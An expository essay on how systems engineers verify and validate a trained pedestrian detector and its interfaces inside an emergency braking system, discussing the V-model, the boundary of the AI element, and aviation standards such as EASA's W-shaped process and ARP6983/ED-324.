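# Verifying and Validating a Machine Learning Subsystem and Its Interfaces

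## Systems, subsystems and trained models

Systems engineers design and build things with many interacting parts, such as aircraft, spacecraft and cars. They split the whole into subsystems, give each subsystem its own requirements, build the subsystems separately, and then put them together and check the result. The checking consists of verification, which confirms by objective evidence that something fulfils its specified requirements, and validation, which confirms that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. Many of these systems now contain a machine learning model, which is a function that a computer fits to examples rather than one that a programmer writes line by line. Systems engineers commonly hold that the same approach still applies. They treat the AI element, meaning one or more trained models plus the data processing they need to run, as a subsystem like the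 others, and they verify and validate it together with its interfaces.

### An emergency brake with a learned detector

A car with automatic emergency braking might have a camera behind the windscreen that sends 30 images a second to a pedestrian detector. For each image, the detector returns a list of rectangles, one around each person it finds, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A tracker links the rectangles from one image to the next, so that ten rectangles in ten images become one person with a distance and a walking speed. A planner compares that person's path with the car's and commands the brakes if the two will soon meet. The detector is the only trained model in this system; the tracker, planner and brake controller are conventional code written by programmers.

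Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, similarly divide an automated driving system into perception, planning and control. They allow for trained models in perception and planning and expect conventional algorithms in control. The emergency brake is simpler, with a single trained model near the front of the chain.

### The V-model

Engineers usually draw the order of their work as a letter V. According to *The V‐Model*, the drawing probably dates from the 1960s and seems to have arisen independently in more than one place. Barry Boehm used it for software in 1979 to stress how much verification and validation matter.

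Engineers start at the top of the V's left arm by writing down what users and other stakeholders need. They turn these needs into requirements for the whole system, use those to derive requirements for each subsystem, and continue down the arm until they reach parts small enough to build. A requirement assigned to a part in this way is called an allocated requirement.

Suppose the car maker requires that the car, travelling at 50 km/h, stop short of a pedestrian who steps into view 25 metres ahead. The car covers 13.9 metres a second. If the brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, the braking distance is v²/2a, or 12.1 metres. That leaves 12.9 metres, or 0.93 seconds of driving, before full braking must begin. The engineers might allow 0.05 seconds for the camera, 0.10 for the detector, 0.30 for the tracker (which waits until several images agree), 0.05 for the planner and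 0.30 for pressure to build up in the brakes. These add up to 0.80 seconds, leaving 0.13 in reserve. Each team can then work to its own time limit without knowing how the other teams meet theirs.

A limit on total delay is easy to divide among subsystems because their delays add. A limit on how often the detector may miss a person is harder to derive because the harm from a miss depends on how the tracker handles a gap of one or two images.

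*Verification*, a chapter of a systems engineering course text, requires engineers to record a verification method for every requirement while they analyse and allocate it. A requirement that nobody can verify is not legitimate under its rule.

Teams build the parts at the bottom of the V, then integrate and test them up the right arm. *Vee Life Cycle Model*, written by Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues for the Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), a free online reference work, describes this process. The project holds a series of reviews as the components are combined into larger subsystems. At each review, the project must show that the parts integrate properly and that objective evidence exists for every requirement. A final validation review closes the integration phase. In the braking example, the detector team first shows on a test bench that the detector responds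 within 0.10 seconds. Then a team connects the camera, detector and tracker and shows that the three together take no more than 0.45 seconds. After that, the whole car drives at a dummy on a test track.

Real projects are less orderly than the drawing. Fairley and colleagues note that teams repeat many of the activities, and that validation with users should continue throughout development.

The V is useful because it lets engineers draw conclusions about the whole system from its parts. If every part meets its allocated requirement and the allocation was sound, the system should meet its top-level requirement, and the system-level tests should mostly confirm that it does. This inference fails if the parts do not fit together as the engineers assumed.

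### Interfaces

SEBoK's *Interface (glossary)* defines an interface as a shared boundary between two functional units, together with its functions, physical signals and other characteristics. Data, timing, energy or control can cross the boundary. Each unit's design also depends on assumptions about the other unit, and these are as much a part of the interface as the signals are. The emergency brake has six interfaces.

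| Interface | Between | What crosses it | An assumption that one side makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene interface | Road and camera | Light | The lens is clean and the road is lit |
| Image interface | Camera and detector | 30 time-stamped images a second | The images resemble those used in training |
| Detection interface | Detector and tracker | Rectangles with confidences | A confidence of 0.9 means the same by night as by day |
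| Track interface | Tracker and planner | Position and speed of each person | Distances start at the front bumper |
| Brake interface | Planner and brake controller | The deceleration that the planner requests | A request stands until the next one replaces it |
| Driver interface | Braking system and driver | Warnings one way, pedal presses the other | A driver who floors the accelerator means to override the brake |

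On large projects, engineers record interfaces in formal documents. According to IEEE's *Interface Management*, the practice grew out of the government and aerospace programmes of the mid-twentieth century, which were too large for people to coordinate informally. An interface requirements document records what each side needs at the boundary. An interface control document specifies the signal formats, communication protocols, mechanical tolerances and electrical characteristics that meet those needs.

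A mistake in a signal's format is usually found quickly, because the receiving program cannot read the message. Mistakes about what a signal means are harder to notice. Suppose the tracker team measures distance from the camera, which sits two metres behind the front bumper, while the planner team assumes distance is measured from the bumper. Every message is well formed, and both teams pass their own tests because each wrote them from its own reading of the interface. The planner then overestimates the distance to objects ahead by two metres, and nobody finds out until the two parts run together.

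Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, cite two earlier studies that counted interface faults in conventional software. Perry and Evangelist found that they made up 68% of the faults in a large real-time system. Basili and Perricone found that they made up 39% of the faults in a medium-sized system, where they were still the largest class. The gap is hard to interpret because the systems differed in size and the share also depends on what a researcher counts as an interface fault. Perry and Stieg remark that other studies of the period took a narrow view of interface faults or had no such category.

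Perry and Stieg surveyed one release of an AT&T system of more than a million lines, in which separate organisations handled requirements, coding and system testing. They sent a questionnaire to the developers who had closed each fault report. The test of the entire system uncovered more requirements, design and coding faults than any other phase, including the earlier tests of isolated portions. They say this was partly because people were looking hardest for faults then. In 15.9% of the reports, there was no fault. Someone had misunderstood an interface or a function, largely because the documentation was informal and out of date. Developers returned about two-thirds of the questionnaires, and management did not allow the researchers to check the answers.

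Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, and classed 87 of Voyager's and 122 of Galileo's as safety-related. These errors had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. This is decent evidence that testing parts separately leaves many faults to be found during integration, though it does not show what share of faults occur at the boundaries of a system that contains a trained model.

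### How a model comes to exist

Brown, McDermott and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence*, divide modern AI systems into those with explicitly programmed decision logic and those that learn it from data. The pedestrian detector is the second kind. It uses supervised learning, in which the computer learns from examples labelled with the right answer.

The work starts with data. People collect road images and draw a rectangle around every pedestrian; these rectangles are the labels. Engineers then choose a model structure, which is Kuwajima and colleagues' term for a model whose parameters do not yet have values. It amounts to a very long formula with blanks in it, often millions of them, and training fills in the blanks. Write x for an image, y for its label, θ for all the parameters together and f(x; θ) for the output of the model. A loss function ℓ measures how far an output lies from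 the label, and the training algorithm tries to make the average loss over the N training examples small:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

It does so in small steps. At each step it works out in which direction a slight change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest, and moves them a little that way:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size. For example, suppose a simplified detector outputs only the probability that an image patch shows a person, and it returns 0.30 for a patch that shows one. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss for that patch is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. If the next step raises the output to 0.35, the loss falls to 1.05. Training repeats such steps over the whole collection of images until the loss no longer falls by a useful amount.

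A low loss on the training images does not show that the detector has learned anything about pedestrians. Deep networks can fit training data even when somebody has assigned the labels at random, as Kuwajima and colleagues point out, and a network that has done so has merely memorised its examples. Engineers therefore hold back part of the data, keep it out of training, and test the finished model on it. If the detector misses 300 of 10,000 pedestrians in the held-out images, they record a miss rate of 3%. (They often set aside another portion to choose between candidate models, and they call it validation data. This has nothing to do with validation in the systems engineer's sense.)

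The 3% can be expected to hold on the road only if the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive. Engineers usually gather one pool of images and divide it into training and test data, so the two resemble each other, but the pool may not closely resemble those roads. Kuwajima and colleagues observe that developers either do not know how close the resemblance is or tacitly assume that it is close enough.

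After testing, the engineers freeze the parameters and install the model in the car, where it computes f(x; θ) for each new image, 30 times a second. The detector in this example receives no labels and its parameters stay fixed, although some machine learning systems keep learning in use.

Nobody has written a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, and it is hard to see how anybody could, because pedestrians vary in age and may carry bags or umbrellas. Kuwajima and colleagues use the example of pedestrian detection for emergency braking to argue that engineers cannot define the function without ambiguity. They regard the missing design specification as unavoidable, since engineers also cannot choose millions of parameters by hand. A reviewer can find the line of code in the planner that triggers braking below a certain time to collision and compare it with the requirement, but the detector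 has no such line for recognizing a pedestrian. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* describes the same difficulty as a semantic gap between requirements, which people write in terms of things like roads and pedestrians, and the model, which works at a statistical level.

Engineers keep some indirect control. They can design the training data, adding night scenes if the detector is weak at night. They can also record the model structure, the data, the step size, the starting parameters and the random seeds so that others can repeat the training. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend both, but know of no widely accepted process for designing the training data.

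### Where the subsystem approach was stated

In May 2021, version 2.4 of SEBoK (2021), the main reference work in systems engineering, added an article by Laura Pullum. The International Council on Systems Engineering, the IEEE Systems Council and the Systems Engineering Research Center maintain SEBoK, which grew out of a project that began in 2009. The editors put the article in "Emerging Knowledge", the least settled part of SEBoK, which is for important topics that may not yet have a large literature, according to SEBoK's *Acknowledgements and Release History*.

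In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, Pullum writes that engineers treat the element with AI capabilities as a subsystem. They conduct verification and validation (V&V) on it and on its interfaces with the other elements, "just as V&V would be conducted on other subsystems". The high-level definitions of V&V stay the same, but Pullum adds that AI elements raise challenges that need approaches beyond the conventional ones.

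The article's first figure shows the phases of requirements, design, and verification and validation, which engineers apply to the whole system and to every subsystem, whether conventional or based on machine learning. The caption credits the layout to the 2020 journal version of a paper by Kuwajima and colleagues, where the corresponding figure is a grid of two levels (system and model) and three steps (requirement, design and verification). The borrowing is a little awkward because Kuwajima and colleagues used their grid to organise a list of open problems, and they concluded that machine learning models lack both the requirements specification and the design specification that the first two steps should produce.

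Pullum also departs from the plain V by allowing requirements for data to flow up from the AI element to the system, in addition to the requirements that flow down to it. For example, if the pedestrian detector needs more images of wet roads at night, the car may need a way to record and store them.

Recent guidance still uses this framing. A draft technical specification on verification and validation analysis for AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers AI components and their interactions with the non-AI components around them. The US Department of Defense (2025) addresses both AI-enabled components and whole systems in its guidebook for test teams, and warns that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

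## Why the definitions of verification and validation do not change

Pullum's claim that the high-level definitions stay the same is easy to check, because engineers take them from a handful of standards. The first definition of verification in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), a shared vocabulary for the field, is "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The wording comes from other standards, including ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which covers system life cycles. ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary, defines validation in almost the same words, except that the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application".

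So verification and validation differ in which requirements they check against. To show this, SEBoK adds "system" before "requirements" in *Verification (glossary)* and "stakeholder" in *Validation (glossary)*. On this reading, engineers verify the car against its written requirements and validate it against what drivers, pedestrians and regulators need from it. IEEE (2025) combines the two in its standard, IEEE 1012, under which engineers check the output of each activity against that activity's requirements and check that the product does what its users need.

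The sources don't agree completely. The 2017 vocabulary lists four definitions of verification, one of which is comparing the products of a development phase with the conditions set at the start of that phase. *System Validation*, by Faisandier and Adcock, compares a system with its design to verify it and with its system requirements to validate it, so some tests that other engineers call verification would count as validation. These disagreements are about which document to compare the product with, and none of them depends on the technology inside the product.

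### Three checks on the emergency brake

The engineers allowed the detector 0.10 seconds per image. To verify that it meets this requirement, they run it on 10,000 recorded images, using the processor the car will use, and log every response time. If the slowest is 0.087 seconds, they have objective evidence that the detector meets the requirement. The test does not establish whether 0.10 seconds was a sensible limit.

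Validating a requirement, according to Faisandier and Adcock, means making sure that it is complete and justified by what stakeholders expect. The car maker required the car to stop from 50 km/h for a pedestrian who steps into view 25 metres ahead. Suppose accident records show that children often run out from between parked cars at 15 metres. The car would travel 11.1 metres in the 0.80 seconds before full braking, which would leave 3.9 metres to brake in. It would hit the child at about 41 km/h even if every part met its requirement, because the requirement for the car is incomplete. Before they build anything, the engineers can discover this and add another requirement, for example that the car slows down beside parked cars.

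To validate the system, the engineers lend finished cars to ordinary drivers for a few weeks. If the cars keep braking for people waiting at bus stops and the drivers switch the system off, it fails in its intended use, even if the engineers have verified every requirement. The conditions of use in validation can be real or simulated, according to Electropedia's *validation* (2024), so a simulator or test track can supply part of the evidence. Faisandier and Adcock would still not treat any result as definitive until the complete system runs in its real environment.

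### The "validation set"

Machine learning engineers use the word "validation" differently. Their validation set is the data they set aside to choose between candidate models and to tune settings, such as the confidence above which the detector reports a person.

A good score on the validation set is not validation in the systems engineer's sense, because nobody has yet checked the model against its intended use. It is also weak evidence for verification, because the engineers picked the model that did best on those images. Suppose they compare 20 candidates on 1,000 pedestrians, and each candidate would miss 3% in the long run. Chance gives each measured miss rate a standard deviation of about 0.54 percentage points (√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1000)). If the candidates' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically show a miss rate of about 2%, and the team will believe it has found a better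 detector. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks this effect, and measuring the chosen model on a test set that played no part in the choice removes it.

The same document can use both senses of validation. *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (Kanal, 2019), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, defines verification and validation as ISO does. Later slides describe cross-validation, in which engineers rotate the portion of data that they hold back, and call it great for non-critical systems. Cross-validation estimates the error on data similar to the data already collected. Engineers still need validation in the older ISO sense to determine whether a car with that error rate is fit to drive through a town.

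### Four premises

Pullum does not set out the subsystem approach as a formal argument, but it needs four premises to work:

1. The definitions of verification and validation do not depend on technology.
2. Engineers can draw a boundary around the AI element and allocate checkable requirements to it.
3. A verified element plus verified interfaces supports claims about the system.
4. The element in service behaves as the one that the engineers verified.

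The premises can fail separately. For instance, if the car maker retrains the detector every month, the definitions still apply, but last month's evidence may no longer apply to the detector in the car.

### Why the definitions fit a trained model

The definitions involve an item, a requirement and evidence, and they do not restrict how the item is made. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the current edition of 15288, a requirement is a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. Engineers can apply the standard's processes to each element of a system, and the elements may include software, data, people and naturally occurring entities. A file of trained parameters can presumably be an element too. The standard does not prescribe a method or technique.

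Other fields use much the same wording. The entry *Verification* in the chemists' Gold Book matches the systems engineers' definition word for word. The entry *Verification* in an Earth observation glossary uses a close variant from metrology, the science of measurement, in which the item being verified may be a material or a measuring system. IEEE has kept almost the same statement of purpose for its own standard since 1998, although it widened the title from software to include systems in 2012 and hardware in 2016.

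The nearest precedent is in AI itself, where Kanal recalls that earlier practitioners borrowed verification and validation for expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists. They verified such a program by checking that its data and logic were consistent, for example by searching for redundant rules, and validated it by asking whether it worked as a problem solver. A neural network has no written rules to check for redundancy, but people still ask whether it meets its requirements and whether it does its job. But Kanal adds that the field still needs "some definitional work". The slides later list robustness as a term that needs a rigorous definition, since engineers have to say what the model should be robust against.

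A trained model will always make some errors, so it may seem unable to meet a requirement in the ordinary sense. Pullum cites a survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka (2019) in which engineers named this imperfection among the main difficulties of machine learning. In *System Verification*, Snoderly and Faisandier describe the comparison in verification as generally binary, meaning that the item either complies or doesn't.

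But a requirement can include an error rate. Suppose the detector must miss fewer than 1% of pedestrians within 40 metres in daylight, and the engineers must show this with 95% confidence. They test it on 3,000 pedestrians drawn independently from those conditions. A detector that missed exactly 1% would miss 30 on average, and would miss 20 or fewer less than 5% of the time. The engineers therefore pass the detector if it misses at most 20, so the verdict is still yes or no even though the requirement is statistical. Snoderly and Faisandier themselves allow statistical requirements, such as mean time to repair or average power consumption, and suggest demonstration as a way to verify them.

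This works only if the test is affordable. Faisandier and Adcock quote a rule from Dennis Buede that a requirement is verifiable if there is a "finite, cost-effective process" for checking it. A 1% limit on the miss rate easily meets this rule, but a limit of one miss in a billion does not, at least by sampling. Kanal counts confidence intervals among the techniques that become impractical when anomalies are rare and failures very costly. The stricter limit is still a requirement, and it is still clear what verifying it would mean, but the premise that engineers can allocate *checkable* requirements to the element no longer holds.

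A trained model does not fit some of the customs around the definitions. Faisandier and Adcock list verification as "glass box", concerned with how the item works inside, and validation as "black box". The inside of the pedestrian detector is millions of numbers, and engineers can compare few of them with any requirement. However, Faisandier and Adcock warn that their table may vary with context, and their formal definition of validation includes neither term.

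### Two awkward detectors

The definitions should also work sensibly in odd cases, such as a detector that meets its specification but is useless. If the specification limits only missed pedestrians, a detector that covers every image with rectangles will pass, and the car will never move. A sensible team would also limit false alarms, say to one false rectangle in 10,000 images. At 30 images a second, the detector processes 108,000 images an hour, so even this strict-looking limit allows about 11 false rectangles an hour. If all of them fall on one poster of a footballer at a bus stop, in consecutive images, the tracker will register them as a person and the car will brake.

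The engineers have verified this detector, but its requirements fail validation. According to a note to the definition of verification in the 2017 vocabulary, a system may meet its stated requirements and still be unsuitable for its users.

The opposite case is a detector that works well but has no specification. Suppose a team trained the detector on whatever images were available, put it in test cars, and saw the cars brake correctly for a year. Nobody can verify the detector, because there are no specified requirements to compare it with. Engineers can still gather evidence to validate the car, which does have stakeholder requirements, but this would go against Snoderly and Faisandier, who hold that validation presupposes that verification has already taken place. Faisandier and Adcock also reject a single global validation of a complex system, arguing that nobody could trace a failure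 to its cause, and a team whose detector has no specification would have roughly the same problem.

This second case is quite realistic. The engineers in Ishikawa and Yoshioka's survey also named the lack of an oracle, meaning that it is difficult or impossible to define the right output for each input. In their draft specification for AI systems, which went back to its committee in October 2025, ISO/IEC write only that *some* AI systems can be verified against specifications. The definitions still apply in both cases because they show what is missing, though they cannot supply it.

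### If all the methods change

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that a definition broad enough to cover chemistry, spacecraft and neural networks is too general to help anyone test a detector. On this view, if engineers must replace every method they have, keeping the terms "verification" and "validation" is of little use to them.

I think that would be right if every method had to be discarded, but Pullum holds that some aspects of conventional verification and validation carry over without modification. The timing test above, for example, would be the same for a detector that a programmer had written by hand. Reading the code to trace each requirement to a line of it does not carry over. Pullum's list of newer approaches includes metamorphic testing, in which engineers who do not know the right output for each input check whether the outputs relate to each other as they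 should. For instance, they might mirror an image and check that the detector's rectangles move to the mirrored positions.

Keeping the definitions fixed also has two modest benefits. Under them, a team cannot call a detector validated just because it scored well on a validation set. The car maker can also combine evidence about the detector and the brake controller in one case for the whole car, since both take the form of a requirement and the evidence that the part meets it. The sceptic is correct that fixed definitions do not make the detector easier to verify, and almost all of the difficulty is in the other three premises.

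### The National Academies and the V-model

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) seems at first to contradict Pullum. It says that the V-model "needs to be changed" to suit machine learning components, and discusses each phase in turn.

In the proposed process, engineers begin the left arm with a catalogue of scenarios covering all the conditions in which the system will operate, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. For each scenario and each learned component, the designers specify the training data they need, because training examples replace a written functional specification. They set an accuracy target by weighing the cost of more data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system. Another suggestion is to have several teams write the requirements independently and to take good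 agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid.

At the bottom of the V, the team collects data, trains the components and calibrates them so that outputs with a stated probability of 0.99 are right 99% of the time. On the right arm, engineers measure error rates and calibration within each scenario. They also check whether the system relies on shortcuts, such as distinguishing bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background, as one system did.

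The emphasis on scenarios can change whether a detector passes. The detector in the earlier example missed 300 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 3%. Suppose 9,500 of the pedestrians appeared by day and 500 by night, and the detector missed 190 by day and 110 by night. Its miss rate is 2% by day and 22% by night. A team with a single limit of 3% would pass this detector, but a team with a limit for each scenario would probably reject it.

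All of these changes affect what engineers write down and how they gather evidence. The National Academies keep the usual definitions in two footnotes. Verification checks whether the system is built correctly, and validation checks whether it is the right system. They also keep the traditional rule that a separate team should do the verification and validation, and add that this team should specify and collect its own data. Pullum also asks for new methods, so someone could accept both documents without contradiction.

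Pullum and the National Academies differ in how much they expect of the existing process. Pullum starts with what carries over from it, then lists open problems for any system in which AI is a key element. The National Academies consider safety-critical systems and conclude, more harshly, that current machine learning components fall short of the standards for such systems. They add that the validity of these components depends partly on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, especially that the training data vary in all the important ways that unfamiliar inputs will. They therefore want an "outer loop" after deployment, in which the system detects novel inputs and engineers collect data on them and retrain it.

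## Drawing the boundary of the AI element

The second premise of the subsystem approach is that engineers can draw a boundary around the AI element and allocate checkable requirements to it. The pedestrian detector takes in images and outputs rectangles, but its trained model needs other programs to prepare the images and clean up the output, and a processor to run it. The engineers must decide which of these belong to the detector, and some choices leave them with a requirement that nobody can check.

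### Post-processing and hardware

Suppose the model returns 10,000 candidate rectangles for every image. Most have a confidence close to zero, and several may surround the same person. A short conventional post-processing program drops the candidates below a confidence threshold and merges those that overlap. With the same model, the detector might miss 15 of 3,000 pedestrians at a threshold of 0.5 and 60 at a threshold of 0.8. Because the miss rate depends on the threshold as well as the model, the earlier requirement to miss fewer than 1% of pedestrians makes sense only for the model and its post-processing together.

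Hardware can also affect a model's output. Developers usually train a model on large servers and then convert it to run on a small processor, often with less precise numbers. If the car's processor stores each parameter as one of 255 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, the values are about 0.008 apart and a parameter of 0.003 rounds to zero. Rounding millions of parameters may hardly change the output, but the engineers have to run the converted model to find out.

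The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) that developers should identify how the training platform differs from the one on which they verify the converted model, and assess how the differences could affect the model's behaviour. They can skip this if they verify all the model's properties on the final platform. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, engineers cannot check how faithfully the final product reproduces the trained model by examining individual pieces of software or hardware, and have to assess it after integration. A boundary around the parameter file alone is therefore too tight.

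### Moving the image resizing

Pre-processing is less clear-cut. Suppose the camera takes images of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels and the model needs 960 by 600, so a program has to halve each dimension. It could average each block of four pixels, or keep one pixel from each block and discard the rest. With a typical lens, a pedestrian's leg 40 metres away might be three pixels wide. Averaging always turns it into one full column of pixels and one fainter column. Discarding pixels leaves either one column or two, depending on where the leg falls.

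Suppose the detector team trained the model on images made by averaging pixels, but the camera's chip discards pixels instead. The detector misses 15 of 3,000 pedestrians on averaged images and 45 on images with discarded pixels. The limit calculated earlier is 20 misses, so the detector passes only on the averaged images.

| Where the resizing is | Who verifies it | What they test | What happens |
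|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the detector; the interface fixes only the image size | Nobody checks the method | The camera team checks for 960 by 600 pixels; the detector team tests on images that it shrank itself | Both teams pass, and the car misses 45 |
| Inside the detector | The detector team | Misses on full-size images from the camera, with the car's own resizing | The team finds 45 misses and corrects the resizing |
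| Outside the detector; the interface requires averaging | The camera team | Pixel values against a reference program | The team finds the wrong method without using a single pedestrian |

The placement of the boundary affects how resizing is tested, as well as which team is responsible for it. Outside the AI element, resizing is ordinary image processing that engineers can check exactly, but inside it is one of many causes of a statistical result. The boundary also determines which time allowance covers resizing. If resizing takes 0.006 seconds and is part of the detector, the detector's slowest response rises from 0.087 to 0.093 seconds, still within its limit of 0.10. If resizing stays with the camera, the 0.006 seconds count towards the camera's allowance of 0.05 seconds.

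The last two arrangements satisfy the premise. The first arrangement fails because no one has a requirement covering how to resize. EASA would have the developers document how to pre-process data both during development and in operation, which should expose the mismatch.

If the AI element included everything that affects the detector, it would include the camera and its lens, and also the tracker, which affects how much a missed detection matters. The element would then contain the whole braking system. The requirement on it would be meaningful, but the engineers would no longer have a subsystem to verify before integration, and they would have to test the element again whenever the lens changed.

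### The training data

The training images stay on the developers' servers and the detector runs without them, so they aren't part of the element in the way the resizing program is. But EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, holds that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 test pedestrians also appeared in the training images by mistake, and the detector has memorised them. It misses none of these and 20 of the other 2,000. The detector passes with 20 misses in total, although it misses 1% of the pedestrians it has not seen before, which is the rate the test should usually reject. A reviewer could not discover this from the finished detector and the test images alone, and would also need to know which images were used in training.

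Developers can reasonably leave the training data and process outside the element but keep them in the evidence for it. Similarly, the compiler used to build a car's conventional software doesn't go into the car, but engineers still record which version they used. EASA asks developers to put the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transformed the data under configuration management, which means identifying each version and controlling changes to it. EASA also expects them to specify how independent the data sets are from one another, though it may tolerate some overlap in less critical applications.

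Regulators do not agree on how much weight this history deserves. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries the draft aviation standard focuses on the development process instead of the deployed product. The FAA wants requirements on characteristics such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, with evidence from the deployed system. However, its list also includes data completeness, meaning that the data used to build the model must cover the valid range of inputs. This would be hard to show from the finished model alone, so even the FAA's approach requires examining the training data.

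### The machine learning constituent

The most detailed attempt to define the boundary comes from aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) outlined what a standard would need to support integrating "ML-enabled sub-systems" into safety-critical aircraft and ground systems. The committee has since been drafting that standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

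SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, calls the AI element the machine learning constituent and defines it as a bounded set of one or more models together with the data processing that they need to run. Developers may implement it in hardware, software or both, and treat it "as a single entity for assurance purposes". Under this definition, the constituent includes the resizing, if the model needs it, and the program that turns raw candidates into rectangles, but not the training images.

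In aviation engineering, an item is a piece of hardware or software that a team develops under its own standard. A constituent can either contain items (category 1) or be part of one (category 2). The pedestrian detector would be in category 1 if the resizing program, the model on its own chip and the post-processing program were three separate items. It would be in category 2 if the car maker wrote one large program for the whole braking system, and the model and its processing were a section of that program. The team would then have to draw the boundary inside the program, and would presumably need to show that the surrounding code cannot disturb the section.

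EASA uses almost the same term, "AI/ML constituent". Its definition resembles category 1 because it describes a collection of items that support one function of a subsystem. The definition explicitly includes the conventional items for pre-processing and post-processing.

The slides call the constituent the transition point between conventional system development and the processes specific to machine learning. Above it, engineers derive requirements and assess safety in the usual way. Inside it, they follow new processes for data, training and testing. They return to the existing standards, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware, when they implement the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this extra layer to the one aviation added earlier for computers shared by several aircraft functions. The brake's system engineers, for example, could give the detector team a time limit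 and a miss rate without knowing anything about training, and the team that programs the chip could work from a description of the finished model.

The slides treat graphics processors and other supporting hardware as "random hardware", apparently meaning parts that fail at random like ordinary hardware. EASA is more cautious about these processors, noting that their timing may be non-deterministic and that tasks can interfere with each other in complex ways, which existing hardware guidance does not cover.

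### Limits on what the draft covers

The first issue of the standard would cover only models that are trained with supervised learning and do not adapt in service. This restriction matters for evidence after a change. The first issue would also leave out information security and human factors, and would apply only up to development assurance level C.

Aviation has five such levels, from A to E, based on the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, which usually means the loss of the aircraft. Level B covers hazardous failures, which might kill a few occupants. Level C covers major failures, such as those that significantly increase the crew's workload. Level D is for failures with minor effects, and level E is for those with none. The level determines how rigorous the development must be and how much evidence the developer must produce,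 but it is not a failure rate.

The car industry has its own safety scale, but aviation engineers would probably place a braking system's pedestrian detector at level A or B if a miss could kill someone and no other part of the car would catch it. Under SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard, developers first assess the hazards of each function and cannot use the standard if the resulting level is above C. There would then be no agreed way to assure what is inside the detector, even though its boundary is clear.

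EASA has similar limits. For now, it will accept supervised learning only in constituents without level A or B items, and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D. For ground systems such as air traffic control, EASA is stricter than the draft, which covers software assurance levels up to 2 (1 is the most demanding). EASA excludes both 1 and 2. It also forbids developers from lowering the level of an item inside a constituent.

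### The W-shaped process

EASA turns the V-model into a W by adding a second dip for learning. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the same shape in ED-324, with a V for design and validation followed by a V for implementation and verification on the target hardware. The trained model sits at the middle peak of the W. For the pedestrian detector, EASA's process would run roughly like this:

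1. The engineers take the requirements that the braking system allocates to the detector and write the detector's own requirements. These cover performance, safety, security and interfaces, as well as the data and the conditions in which the detector must work.
2. They validate these requirements by conventional methods, with experts on both the car and the detector checking that the list is correct and complete.
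3. They collect and label images, then divide them into training, validation and test sets.
4. They train the model and verify it on the development servers. It misses 15 of the 3,000 test pedestrians.
5. They convert the model for the car's processor. The result is the inference model, the version that will actually run.
6. They run the same test on the inference model. It misses 19, which is still a pass, but they have to explain the four extra misses.
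7. They test the complete detector on the car's processor, and then in the braking system with representative interfaces and the real camera.
8. They check that their own verification was complete, including whether the test images cover all the specified conditions.
9. They verify each of the detector's requirements with the detector fully integrated in the car.

In practice, the steps don't run strictly in order, since EASA expects teams to repeat many of them. Step 1 also involves deriving the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the detector must handle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a detailed method for deriving it.

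The last step best fits Pullum's claim that engineers verify the AI element as they would any other subsystem. It appears in the contents list of an earlier EASA concept paper as "Verification of (sub)system requirements allocated to the AI/ML constituent". In Issue 2, EASA regards the step as covered by traditional methods and names the same aviation guideline that engineers use for systems with no trained model. EASA treats the validation of requirements in step 2 the same way. Most of what is new falls between these two steps, in the data, the training and the conversion.

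This supports Pullum's picture of a conventional outside and an unconventional inside, but only as a plan for dividing the work. The engineers can finish the last step only if every requirement from the first step was checkable. A requirement to "detect pedestrians reliably" would go through the whole W-shaped process unchanged and leave them with nothing to test at the end.

### Where the rules stand

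None of this is binding yet. EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the chapter on high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the general framework to individual parts of aviation. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them.

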